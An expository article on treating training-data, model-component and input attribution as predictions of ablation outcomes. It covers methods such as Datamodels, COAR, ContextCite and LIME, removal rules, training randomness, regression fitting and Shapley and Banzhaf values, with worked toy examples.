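# Attribution to Training Data, Model Components and Inputs as Counterfactual Prediction

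## What does it mean to treat attribution as prediction?

Attribution scores how much each training example, model component or part of the input matters to a machine-learning model's output. A separate research community developed around each of these three kinds of element. Data attribution belongs to the study of datasets, component attribution to mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes), and feature attribution to the older field of explainable AI. But the scores can all be used to predict what the model would output if some of the elements were missing.

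Most of the models are neural networks, large functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. A classifier sorts inputs into classes by computing a raw score for each class, called a logit, and choosing the class with the highest one. A language model similarly computes a logit for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and produces text one token at a time. Neural networks have layers of smaller units between input and output. In image networks, these are often convolution filters, small grids of parameters that respond to a local pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. Transformers, which include most language models, contain attention heads, each of which computes weights over the tokens of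 a text and uses them to copy information from one position to another.

Each kind of attribution answers a question about how a model's output would change if something were removed. For training data, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, studied CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. They found that for half of the test photos, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen images from the 50,000 used for training makes the classifier label the photo wrongly. For model components, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, set the weights of three of a network's 22,720 convolution filters to zero, and the network stopped mistaking a ballpoint pen for a keyboard. For inputs, one can ask whether a language model that answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a supplied article would give the same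 answer without one of the article's sentences. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, describe all of these as ablation, which means removing something and measuring how the output shifts. Removing a training image takes far more computation than removing a sentence, because the model has to be trained again rather than just run once more.

### The output as a function of what remains

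The elements are numbered 1 to N, and S is the set of elements that remain after an ablation. The output function f(S) gives the single number that results. Computing it requires a removal rule, a procedure that counts as removing an element, such as deleting a sentence from the prompt, setting a filter's weights to zero, or retraining without an image. When S contains every element, f(S) is the model's actual output, and its values for all other sets are counterfactual outputs.

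Notation differs slightly between papers. Ilyas and colleagues define f as the outcome of training on a subset of the data and evaluating on one fixed test image. Because training involves chance, at least in the parameters' starting values, this f is a random variable, and they estimate its average by training many networks on the same subset. Shah and colleagues write the ablated components in the brackets instead of the remaining ones, which changes only the notation.

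Researchers also have to choose which number to predict. Recording only whether the model was right would discard its confidence, so both papers use the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. For text, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) starts from the probability p that the model would produce its original response and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). This spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. For example, moving from 0.99 to 0.999 changes p by only 0.009 but raises the converted value from about 4.6 to 6.9.

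N elements have 2^N subsets. An article of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10^29, so nobody can tabulate f. A surrogate is a simple function g that predicts f(S) from the list of remaining elements alone, with no information about what they contain. The most common form is the additive surrogate:

g(S) = w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over every element i in S

Here w₀ is a constant and wᵢ is the fixed score of element i. The predicted drop in the output when a set of elements is removed is the sum of their scores. Anyone can therefore check these attributions by ablating the elements and comparing the actual drop with the predicted one.

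A surrogate gives up some accuracy for a form that people can read. Shah and colleagues observe that the network's own computation is already an exact account of how components combine into an output, but that it doesn't help anyone understand the model. In the Antarctica case, the surrogate gave up little accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted an additive surrogate to the 98 sentences using 32 ablations and found that two sentences were mainly responsible for the response. Under random ablations, the outputs fell into four clusters, one for each combination of those two sentences being present or absent, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

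### A toy case

Effects are not always additive. For example, an output may depend on three elements, a, b and c. Elements a and b are redundant, so the output gains 2 whether one or both are present. Element c adds 1 whether or not a and b are present.

| Elements kept | f |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| c | 1 |
| a | 2 |
| b | 2 |
| a, b | 2 |
| a, c | 3 |
| b, c | 3 |
| a, b, c | 3 |

The leave-one-out effect of an element is the drop in output when only that element is removed. For a it is f(a, b, c) − f(b, c) = 3 − 3 = 0, and for b it is also 0. For c it is 3 − 2 = 1. Removing a and b together lowers the output by 2, from 3 to 1, so a reader who concluded from these scores that only c matters would be wrong.

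No additive surrogate can match all eight values either. To match the rows for "none", "a" and "b", it needs a constant of 0 and a score of 2 for each of a and b. It then predicts 4 when both are present, but the true value is 2. This difference is an interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects leave out.

The same arithmetic applies to training data, components and inputs. In training data, a and b could be two near-duplicate photos of a plane against a blue sky. Ilyas and colleagues discuss a larger version of this case, in which the training set contains many such photos. The network will then do well on a new one whichever single photo is missing, so each photo gets little weight, even though the group as a whole may matter a lot. If a and b are components, they could be two attention heads, where zeroing one leaves the output intact as long as the other still works.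 If they are inputs, they could be two sentences in a prompt that state the same fact.

### Counterfactual outputs and counterfactual explanations

The word "counterfactual" has another established use in this literature. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining an automated decision by describing the closest possible world in which the decision is different. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, the explanation gives the smallest change to that person's details that would have led to approval. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes the goal as practical guidance on the steps a consumer might take to get a different result. It adds that finding the smallest change requires a way to compare changes in different features, which have no natural common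 scale.

Attribution as prediction starts with a given ablation and predicts the output, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts with a desired output and searches for a change that produces it. For example, the smallest removal that brings the toy output below 2 is a and b together. A counterfactual explanation would report that pair, while an attribution method would report a score for each of the three elements.

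A good surrogate does help with the search. Ilyas and colleagues used theirs to propose small sets of training images whose removal should flip a prediction, then retrained to check. Shah and colleagues found the three filters behind the ballpoint-pen error similarly, by looking for ablations that their surrogate predicted would raise the correct-class margin on the misclassified picture without affecting other pictures.

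Both kinds of counterfactual describe the model, not the world outside it. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026), for example, a large score for promotions means that the forecasting model relies on its promotion data, but doesn't show whether promotions cause sales. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that confusing attribution with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses.

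### From LIME to component models

Researchers have written about replacing complicated functions with simple stand-ins since at least 1989. In modern machine learning, the usual starting point is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain single predictions of any classifier. LIME drops words from a text at random, or greys out patches of an image, and runs the classifier on each altered version. It then fits a linear function to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original and limiting how many words or patches can receive a score.

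In one demonstration, a classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed one of its predictions to input words such as "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject. The classifier relied on "Posting" because of a flaw in the training data, where the word appears in 22% of examples and 99% of those belong to the atheism class.

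Ilyas and colleagues used the same construction as LIME, but instead of varying the input to a fixed model, they varied the training set and kept the test image fixed. They called the resulting surrogate a datamodel. Each observation used to fit it required training a network, and for CIFAR-10 they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. They saw an advantage in varying the training set, since leaving out a training image has a plain meaning and "removing" a pixel does not. They also acknowledged that they had very little justification for expecting an additive function to capture the training of a deep network, but on new random halves, predicted and actual margins correlated at more than 0.99.

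Two years later, Shah and colleagues applied the idea to components inside the network. They named the general task component modeling and its additive case component attribution, and placed both in a line of research that includes LIME and datamodels. Their method, COAR, zeroes random groups of components and fits a linear function to the resulting margins. For the network with 22,720 filters, its predictions correlated at 0.65 with the measured effects of zeroing a random 5% of them, compared with 0.34 for scores taken from leave-one-out effects. The 0.65 is not comparable to the higher figure for datamodels. The datamodel figure pools many test images, whose margins differ widely whatever the training subset, and averages each outcome over 100 networks. The COAR figure is an average of correlations within single images.

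*ContextCite*, also from 2024, applied the method to inputs again, ablating the sentences of a prompt where LIME had ablated words. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a single technique, fitting a linear surrogate to random ablations, that had already been used for attribution to training examples, input features, model internals and prompts. The methods are alike partly because three of them, Datamodels, COAR and *ContextCite*, came out of MIT and share an author, Aleksander Mądry.

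### One field or three

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that the three kinds of attribution work in mostly the same way but differ in what they examine. Methods of all three kinds rely on perturbations (changing something and measuring the result), gradients (derivatives, which give the effect of a very small change), or linear approximations such as LIME. The table below is a condensed version of the paper's, with one or two examples per cell.

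| Technique | Input features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct perturbation | Occlusion: cover part of an image in grey | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing: restore one activation in a corrupted run |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Other game-theoretic scores | Banzhaf interaction index | Data Banzhaf | none |
| Learned masks | L2X | none | Subnetwork probing |
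| First-order gradients | Gradient × input | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Second-order gradients | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | none |
| Gradients or effects along a path | Integrated Gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

Shapley values, which come from game theory, average an element's effect over all the subsets it could join. A learned mask comes from an optimisation that searches for the elements a model doesn't need. Second-order methods use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which captures how the effect of one change depends on another.

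Zhang and colleagues treat the three empty cells as research directions, and suggest in particular that component methods could borrow the Hessian. Their text also describes the other game-theoretic scores as missing for training data, although their table lists Data Banzhaf there. The table covers only representative methods, so an empty cell is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Some gaps may also have a practical cause. For example, learning a mask over training examples would require retraining, or differentiating through training, at every step of the search. Butler and colleagues have since narrowed one gap by measuring interactions between attention heads, which comes close to the missing game-theoretic scores for components.

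The paper finds that the methods share ideas as well as techniques. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, TRAK averages data attributions over several trainings, and causal tracing can average over several corrupted runs, all to get steadier scores. Every kind of attribution also takes a lot of computation at scale, gives results that vary with the random seed, and lacks an agreed test. Zhang and colleagues expect a solution found for one kind to be relevant to the others. They base this on similarities between the methods, not on experiments, so it is best read as a hypothesis.

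Zhang and colleagues also present the opposing view, that these research areas have benefited from developing separately and will continue to. Each area has its own motives and its own alternatives to compare against. Researchers can compare feature attribution with models designed to be interpretable from the start, data attribution with coresets (small subsets that train a model nearly as well as the full data), and component attribution with pruning, which removes parts a network can do without. Someone choosing training data learns more from a comparison with a coreset than from one with a method for highlighting pixels. Zhang and colleagues reply that this is not a strong argument against unification. They are right about techniques, since a researcher can borrow a method from another area and still evaluate it by the standards of their own. The objection is stronger when applied to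 aims, because many people who study components want to find the algorithm a network carries out, and a list of scores is at best a step towards that.

Treating attribution as prediction means that the scores are meant to forecast the results of ablations, and are wrong to the extent that they do not. Two methods that both rely on perturbation can perform very differently by this standard. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* starts from a blank input, reveals groups of inputs in a fixed order, and credits each group with the change in the forecast when it appears. The credits sum exactly to the difference between the full forecast and the blank one. In the toy case, revealing a, then b, then c gives credits of 2, 0 and 1, which sum to 3. But the credit of 2 for a is wrong as a prediction, because removing a alone leaves the forecast unchanged. If b is revealed before a, the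 credit of 2 goes to b instead.

The same difference appears in the unified theory Zhang and colleagues hope for. They note that eight feature-attribution methods all approximate a model's output around one input, and differ only in the neighbourhood they consider and the error they minimise. They suggest that data attribution might approximate the model's weights as a function of the training data, whereas datamodels approximate the output directly.

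Prediction is one of several aims of attribution. *ContextCite* separates contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a model to produce a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, a contributive method should find that sentence, but a corroborative method may find nothing. Cherian, in *Data Attribution*, adds a game-theoretic category, in which scores must satisfy fixed rules. One rule gives a score of zero to a training example that never changes the result, whatever subset it joins. Another gives equal scores to interchangeable examples, so in the toy case a and b must share the credit equally. *Data Attribution at Scale*, a tutorial at ICML 2024, uses the term "predictive data attribution" for the part of the field concerned with prediction.

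We also need to specify exactly what an attribution score predicts. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) examines models whose later training data depend on what they have already learned, and finds that papers in this area use similar language for different counterfactuals. The papers differ in what they remove, how they treat the later data after the removal, and which result they measure. Two sets of scores may therefore disagree even though each correctly predicts the result of its own ablation.

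## What counts as removing an example, a component or an input?

The value of f(S) depends on the removal rule, and each kind of element needs a different experiment. Researchers remove inputs and components from a finished model, but have to train a new model to remove a training example. Zhang and colleagues hold that the three kinds of attribution differ mainly in what they examine, and the shared notation seems to support them, but the three also differ in how elements are removed. Scores that predict well under one removal rule can be wrong under another, even for the same element and model.

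### Inputs

Researchers can delete a sentence from a prompt, and a language model can process the rest like any other prompt. Many other models need a value for every input, so researchers have to replace whatever they remove. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares how 26 explanation methods do this. The simplest rule is to replace the missing inputs with a fixed baseline, such as zeros, grey pixels or, for words, a placeholder token.

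Other rules average over many replacements. The marginal rule draws values for the missing inputs from the dataset without regard to the inputs that remain, runs the model on each combination and averages the outputs. The conditional rule also averages, but draws the missing values only from cases that agree with the remaining inputs. If M is the model, X a random case from the data and x_S the inputs kept, the conditional rule is:

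f(S) = E[M(X) | X_S = x_S]

These rules can give the same input very different scores. Suppose a model uses two facts about a building, whether it has a lift and whether it is tall, to predict how far a flat's rent exceeds a base rate. The model outputs 100 with a lift and 0 without one, and ignores the height. Half of the buildings in the data have a lift, half are tall, and 90% of the tall ones have a lift. The table gives the leave-one-out effect of the lift under each rule for a flat in a tall building with a lift.

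| Removal rule | What replaces "lift" | Output after removal | Score of the lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | "no lift" every time | 0 | 100 |
| Marginal | "lift" in 50% of draws | 50 | 50 |
| Conditional | "lift" in 90% of draws | 90 | 10 |

The rules also give different results for the height. The marginal and conditional rules both give 50 when both facts are removed. Restoring the height raises the conditional output to 90, because most tall buildings have lifts, but leaves the marginal output at 50. The conditional rule can therefore credit an input that the model does not use.

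Covert and colleagues nonetheless favour the conditional rule. They treat a model's output as an estimate of the outcome given all the inputs, so f(S) should be an estimate given only some of them. They prove that only the conditional average makes the two estimates consistent with the laws of probability for the actual data. The marginal rule does so only if the inputs are independent, and a fixed baseline does so only for an imaginary dataset in which every case has the baseline values. Their argument is convincing if the aim is to measure how much information each input carries. Someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses would still object to crediting the height.

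Fixed baselines and the marginal rule also create unusual inputs. In half of its draws, the marginal rule gives the rent model a tall building without a lift, a combination found in only 5% of the data. The rent model is too simple for that to matter, but a neural network may respond unpredictably to a photo with a grey square if no training photo had one.

The conditional rule avoids such combinations but is hard to apply, because with many inputs, few or no cases in the data match the values of the inputs that were kept. One approximation uses a generative model to replace the removed inputs with plausible values. Another trains the original model with randomly chosen inputs set to zero, so that it learns to treat a zero as "missing" rather than as an actual value.

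Some common procedures don't fully remove the input. Blurring part of a photo leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable. For tables of data, LIME replaces a category with one of the other categories, so the replacement still depends on the original value. In the rent example, LIME would always turn "lift" into "no lift".

### Components

Researchers usually ablate a component by overriding its activation, the value it passes to the rest of the network. Li and Janson compared several rules for choosing the replacement value on GPT-2-small, an early language model, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). Their test prompts resembled "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They measured damage as the ablated model's average loss against the full model's predictions.

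The table shows their results for attention heads and for the other main blocks of the network. The third column gives the damage under optimal ablation as a share of the damage under each rule, for the median component. The last column gives the rank correlation between each rule's scores and those from counterfactual ablation.

| Rule | What replaces the activation | Optimal damage as a share of this rule's | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
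|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | Its average over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | Its value on another random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | Its value on the same prompt with different names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson explain these gaps by separating two effects of an ablation. Deletion removes information that later layers needed, while spoofing gives those layers misleading information through the replacement. For example, a resampled activation may carry a name from another prompt, so the network treats the current prompt as a different one. A replacement may also conflict with what the remaining components supply, producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

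Optimal ablation is meant to measure the effect of deletion alone. It replaces a component's output with the single constant that gives the lowest loss across prompts. No other rule that ignores the prompt can do less damage, because the damage from random replacements is an average over their possible values, which can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Since the constant also contains no information about the particular prompt, Li and Janson attribute any further damage under the zero, mean and resample rules to spoofing. For the median component, spoofing accounts for about nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing.

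Li and Janson's reasoning supports using optimal ablation to measure the information a component carries about individual prompts, with two reservations. They acknowledge that even the best constant may pass slightly misleading information to the rest of the network. The constant also depends on the chosen task and can preserve any effect of the component that is the same on every prompt. A head that always contributes the same useful signal would score near zero under mean or optimal ablation, but could score highly under zero ablation.

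Zeroing a component can do a lot of damage in a transformer because every component reads from and writes to a shared set of values called the residual stream. Even an irrelevant component's output is part of what later layers normally receive. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing this output may therefore disturb later components that do matter. Mean ablation instead writes typical information to the stream. When the paper's experiments cut a model down to the parts needed for one task, zero ablation required keeping more components than mean ablation did to maintain good performance.

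Shah and colleagues say that ablating a component, which COAR does by zeroing, does not remove it, because the component stays in the network's computation and the ablation systematically shifts activations away from their usual values. COAR's scores predict how this shift changes the output, not how a network built without the component would behave.

The shift grows with the number of components ablated. Zeroing 1% of the filters in a small image network lowered its accuracy only slightly, but zeroing 15% lowered it considerably. An image transformer lost less accuracy at the same fraction. Shah and colleagues ablated only 5% or 10% of components at a time in their main image experiments, so that the ablated network would still resemble the original.

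They also tried halving activations instead of zeroing them. The two rules gave similar scores, and scores fitted on halved activations predicted the effects of zeroing. This is only weak evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter, because halving also moves every activation toward zero. Replacing an activation with its mean, or with its value on another input, can move it in a different direction.

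### Training examples

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) multiplies the loss on each training example i by a weight wᵢ, which is 1 when the example is included. Retraining without the example means retraining with wᵢ set to 0.

A network retrained without some examples can adapt to their absence, because training fits all of its parameters to the smaller dataset. It processes a test image as any ordinary trained network would. In an ablated network, the later layers keep parameters that were trained with the missing component present. Ablating a finished model measures how much that model relies on an element, whereas retraining measures how much better or worse the result would be if the remaining elements could adjust to its absence.

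This difference comes from the removal rule, not the kind of element, since researchers can also retrain a model without one of its inputs. Several methods in the survey by Covert and colleagues train a separate model for each set of inputs. If the rent model's predictions are correct, the best model trained without the lift column would predict 90 for a flat in a tall building. The lift would then score 10, as it does under the conditional rule. Covert and colleagues prove that the two rules agree whenever every model makes the best possible predictions from its inputs. But the retrained model is a different model, so its behaviour may reveal little about how the original works.

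Removal by retraining is less clear-cut for a model that collects its own training data, because removing one experience may change what the model does next and therefore which data it collects. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* treats this change in the later data as part of the effect to be predicted. Retraining on the original data with one experience deleted would miss this change.

### The cost of one query

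A query is one measurement of f(S). For an input or a component, a query takes at least one forward pass, which is a single run of the finished model. Shah and colleagues used between 50,000 and 200,000 forward passes for each image they explained, depending on the network. Rules that average over replacements need several passes per query, and optimal ablation also requires searching for its constant.

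For training data, a query takes an entire training run. Ilyas and colleagues reduced this to 17 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 network on one A100, a processor made for machine learning. A machine with eight A100s could train 40,000 networks a day, so training the 300,000 behind their datamodels would take about seven and a half days. Explaining more predictions doesn't require more training, however. The same networks provided the measurements for all 10,000 test images and all 50,000 training images.

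Repeated training takes far more compute for large language models than for smaller models, so most data attribution methods for large language models estimate the effect of retraining without doing it.

### The average model and the particular model

Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If a model retrained without an example gives a different output, the removal may not be the cause. Ablating inputs or components avoids this problem because it requires no retraining. Some ablation rules use randomly drawn replacements, but averaging over the draws is part of the rule.

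Ilyas and Engstrom separate the effect of chance from the error of the attribution method. Let w be the list of example weights, f(w) the output of one training run with those weights, and f̂(w) the predicted output. If E is the average over training randomness, the expected squared error is:

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

The first term on the right is the reducible error, the squared distance between the prediction and the average output. The second is the irreducible error, the variance of the output between runs, which no method can lower by analysing the data. Suppose four equally likely runs on the same data give losses of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. Their average is 1.0 and their variance is 0.02. A prediction of 1.1 has a reducible error of 0.01 and a total error of 0.03. Even the best possible prediction, 1.0, has a total error of 0.02.

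The irreducible part can be large. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models several times on each of many random subsets of a dataset. They divided the variance between runs on the same subset by the variance due to the choice of subset. For the median test example, this ratio was 3.43 for an image network on CIFAR-10, but only 0.19 for a language model that judged whether a sentence answers a question and 0.39 for GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text.

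If λ is this ratio and R is the number of runs averaged for each subset, a perfect predictor of the average output would have a correlation of 1/√(1 + λ/R) with the measured outputs. For λ = 3.43, the correlation would be about 0.48 for single runs and 0.77 for averages of five. A low correlation on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect noisy measurements as well as poor attribution. Averaging R runs per subset reduces the noise but requires R times as many training runs.

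Ilyas and Engstrom propose a different target that has no irreducible error. In their single-model setting, they fix everything in training that would otherwise be random, including the starting parameters and the order of the data. The same weights on the training examples then always produce the same model, so any error comes from the prediction.

A team choosing data for its next model needs to predict the average outcome of training a new model without an example. Someone investigating why an existing model gave a harmful answer needs to predict how that particular model would have turned out without the example. This is the single-model setting, and it requires being able to repeat the model's training exactly. The result may also be specific to that run, since the same example could have had a different effect with other starting parameters.

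A method that perfectly predicted results for single models would also predict the average over random seeds, because one could apply it to many differently seeded runs and average the predictions. The reverse is not true, since an average doesn't determine the individual results. Fixing the randomness makes exact prediction possible in principle, but it can still be difficult because in many standard training procedures, slightly changing the weight of one example changes the output erratically. MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, requires a procedure in which the output responds smoothly to such changes.

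Both targets can miss a change in how much outputs vary between training runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead predict how removing an example changes the whole distribution of outputs across runs. In a small curve-fitting problem, removing one data point shifted the average output the most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the outputs vary much more between retrained models. They also searched MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for examples whose removal would change the variance a lot and the average only a little. Retraining without those examples produced the predicted changes.

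## How are attribution scores learned from ablation experiments?

The most direct way to obtain scores that predict ablations is to run many ablations and fit the scores to the results. Datamodels, COAR and ContextCite all work this way. Once researchers have chosen the elements, the removal rule and the output function, they follow the same steps for training images, convolution filters and sentences:

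1. Draw a random subset of the elements to keep.
2. Ablate the other elements and record the output.
3. Repeat with new subsets. Each record pairs a list of ones and zeros, showing which elements were present, with a single number.
4. Fit an additive surrogate to the records by linear regression.
5. Take the fitted coefficients as the scores, and check the surrogate's predictions on subsets that played no part in the fit.

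The regression looks for the constant w₀ and the scores wᵢ that bring the surrogate's predictions g(S) closest to the recorded outputs f(S). Ordinary least squares minimises the average squared error over the m recorded subsets:

(1/m) × the sum of (f(S) − g(S))² over the recorded subsets S

LASSO, a common alternative, adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the scores' absolute values. A larger λ sets more scores to exactly zero, which makes the surrogate sparse, with only a few nonzero scores. The table compares the main experiments with each method.

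| | Datamodels (CIFAR-10) | COAR (image networks) | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | 50,000 training images | 2,306 or 22,720 convolution filters, or 82,944 rows of a transformer's weight matrices | Sentences in a prompt, averaging 32 to 166 depending on the dataset |
| Output function | Correct-class margin | Correct-class margin | log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the original response |
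| Share removed | 50% | 10% for the smallest network, 5% for the other two | Each sentence with probability 1/2 |
| Ablations | 300,000 training runs, shared by all test images | 50,000, 100,000 or 200,000 forward passes per image | 32 to 256 forward passes per response |
| Regression | LASSO | Ordinary least squares | LASSO |

The choice of regression depends partly on the number of records per score. Ordinary least squares cannot determine N scores and a constant from fewer than N + 1 ablations. Shah and colleagues had enough, with about 22 ablations per component on their smallest network and 2.4 on their largest. For the article about Antarctica, ContextCite had 32 records for 98 sentences. Infinitely many sets of scores would fit those records perfectly, and most would predict new ablations badly. LASSO narrows the choice by favouring sets with few nonzero scores and small values.

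Ilyas and colleagues had six trained networks for every training image, but they still needed the penalty. Scores fitted without it on 300,000 networks predicted outputs for new subsets less accurately than scores fitted with the best λ on 10,000 networks. The unpenalised scores overfitted the recorded subsets, including chance differences between training runs. Zeroing filters in a finished network introduces no such differences, which may help explain why COAR works without a penalty.

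Ilyas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in a surrogate. Estimation error comes from having too few records, so more ablations reduce it. Misspecification error arises because the true output is not additive, and it remains even with more ablations.

### An exact fit to the toy case

The toy case from the first section has only eight subsets, so we can measure them all and fit the surrogate without estimation error. Elements a and b are redundant, so having either or both adds a total of 2, while c always adds 1. If all eight subsets count equally, least squares gives a, b and c a score of 1 each, with a constant of 0.5.

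The score of a is the average output of the subsets that contain a minus the average output of those that don't. The four subsets with a have outputs of 2, 2, 3 and 3, which average 2.5, and the four without it have outputs of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which average 1.5, so the score is 1. The least-squares score equals this difference in means whenever elements are included independently of one another.

Every prediction is off by 0.5. The surrogate predicts 3.5 for the full set, where the output is 3, and 0.5 for the empty set, where it is 0. The mean squared error is therefore 0.25. Since the outputs have a variance of 1, the surrogate explains 75% of the variance (R² = 0.75).

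These scores are more informative than the leave-one-out effects, which were 0 for both a and b. They correctly predict that removing a and b together lowers the output by 2, but they also predict that removing either one alone lowers it by 1, when the actual drop is 0. Any additive surrogate will get at least one of these three removals wrong, because it predicts that the joint drop is the sum of the individual drops.

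With λ = 0.1 and the same eight subsets, LASSO would shrink all three scores from 1 to 0.8, and would give a score of zero to any element whose least-squares score was 0.2 or less. The zeros make the surrogate easier to read, but can hide many elements that each matter slightly.

An older method of data attribution also takes a difference in means. In 2020, Feldman and Zhang compared how often networks classified an image correctly when a given training example was in their random training subset and when it was not. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, with random halves of the data and an unlimited number of networks, this gives the same scores as a least-squares regression on correctness, up to a rescaling. In practice, the older estimates predicted model outputs much less well than datamodels did. Ilyas and colleagues trace the gap to their use of LASSO, more networks, and margins instead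 of right-or-wrong outcomes.

### Why the same element can have different scores

The toy scores of 1, 1 and 1 depend on how often the ablations remove each element. Suppose the ablation distribution keeps each element independently with probability p. When a is present, a and b contribute 2 for certain. When a is absent, they contribute 2 only if b is present, which is 2p on average. The score of a is therefore:

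2 − 2p = 2(1 − p)

By symmetry b has the same score, while c always scores 1. The table compares the resulting predictions for removals from the full set.

| Chance of keeping each element | Predicted drop without a (the score of a) | Predicted drop without a and b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Actual drop | 0 | 2 |

With p = 0.95, the scores are close to the leave-one-out effects and capture almost none of the joint effect of a and b. The surrogate nevertheless seems to fit better than before, with an R² of about 0.84. Only 0.25% of subsets lack both a and b, so the errors on those subsets hardly affect the average. A high R² under one ablation distribution therefore does not guarantee good predictions under another.

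Elements that work only in combination show the opposite pattern. If the output rose by 2 only when a and b were both present, each would score 2p. At p = 0.95 their scores would sum to 3.8, although removing both from the full set would lower the output by only 2.

An attribution score therefore depends on the ablation distribution as well as the model, which complicates comparisons between training examples, model components and inputs. Datamodels and ContextCite usually remove half of the elements at a time, but COAR removes only 5% or 10%. By the formula above, two redundant elements together worth 2 would score about 1 each under Datamodels or ContextCite and between 0.1 and 0.2 each under COAR. A low COAR score for a filter is therefore weaker evidence that the filter has no role than a low ContextCite score would be for a sentence.

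Scores depend even more on p when the group of redundant elements is larger. If any one of k elements is enough to add 2, each scores 2(1 − p)^(k − 1). For ten near-duplicate training images, each score is about 0.004 when p is 0.5 and 0.77 when p is 0.1. Small training subsets often exclude all ten images, so the regression can detect their effect.

Ilyas and colleagues found signs of this in real data. They trained about four million networks on subsets containing 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the images. For one test image, the datamodel fitted on 10% subsets gave its largest scores to near-duplicates that the 50% datamodel did not identify. For other images, the 50% datamodel found similar images that the 10% one missed. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that small subsets reveal the effects of large groups, while large subsets are better at isolating a few decisive images. When most of the data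 is missing, the effect of one image's absence is hard to separate from the effects of the others. The researchers saw the same pattern in a simulation with overlapping groups of data, but they have no general theory of which fraction to choose.

COAR's scores also depend on the fraction of components removed. Shah and colleagues fitted one set of scores by removing 5% of a network's filters at a time and another by removing 10%. The first set was better at predicting the effects of small ablations, and the second at predicting the effects of large ones.

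The dependence can still be mild enough for scores to predict the effects of other kinds of ablation. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels on random halves of CIFAR-10, then used them to predict the effects of removing between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full training set. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.96. Pooling removals of very different sizes makes a high correlation easier to reach, but the result does show that these scores were useful beyond random halves.

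### Shapley and Banzhaf values as regressions

Two scores from game theory amount to particular choices of ablation distribution. Lloyd Shapley proposed the first in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members, and John Banzhaf proposed the second in 1964. Both average an element's marginal contribution, which is the change in output when the element joins a subset S of the others. The Banzhaf value gives every such subset equal weight:

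Banzhaf value of i = (1 / 2^(N − 1)) × the sum of [f(S with i) − f(S)] over all S without i

The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to every subset size, and divides that weight equally among the subsets of each size. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the formula is:

Shapley value of i = (1/N) × the sum of [f(S with i) − f(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|) over all S without i

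When subsets are sampled uniformly (p = 0.5), an element's least-squares score equals its Banzhaf value, which is its average marginal contribution to all subsets of the other elements. Both equal the difference in mean output with and without the element. ContextCite would therefore estimate the Banzhaf value of each sentence if it had no LASSO penalty. Datamodels fitted on random halves of the training set estimate a closely related value for each training image.

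Shapley values also solve a regression, as Charnes and colleagues showed and Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, restate. Each subset's squared error has the weight:

1 / (C(N, |S|) × |S| × (N − |S|))

This weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, so the surrogate has to match the outputs for both exactly. The Shapley values therefore sum to the difference between the output for the full set and the output for the empty set. Among the other subsets, the nearly empty and nearly full ones get the most weight. With 100 elements, the subsets of size 1 together have about 25 times the weight of all the subsets of size 50.

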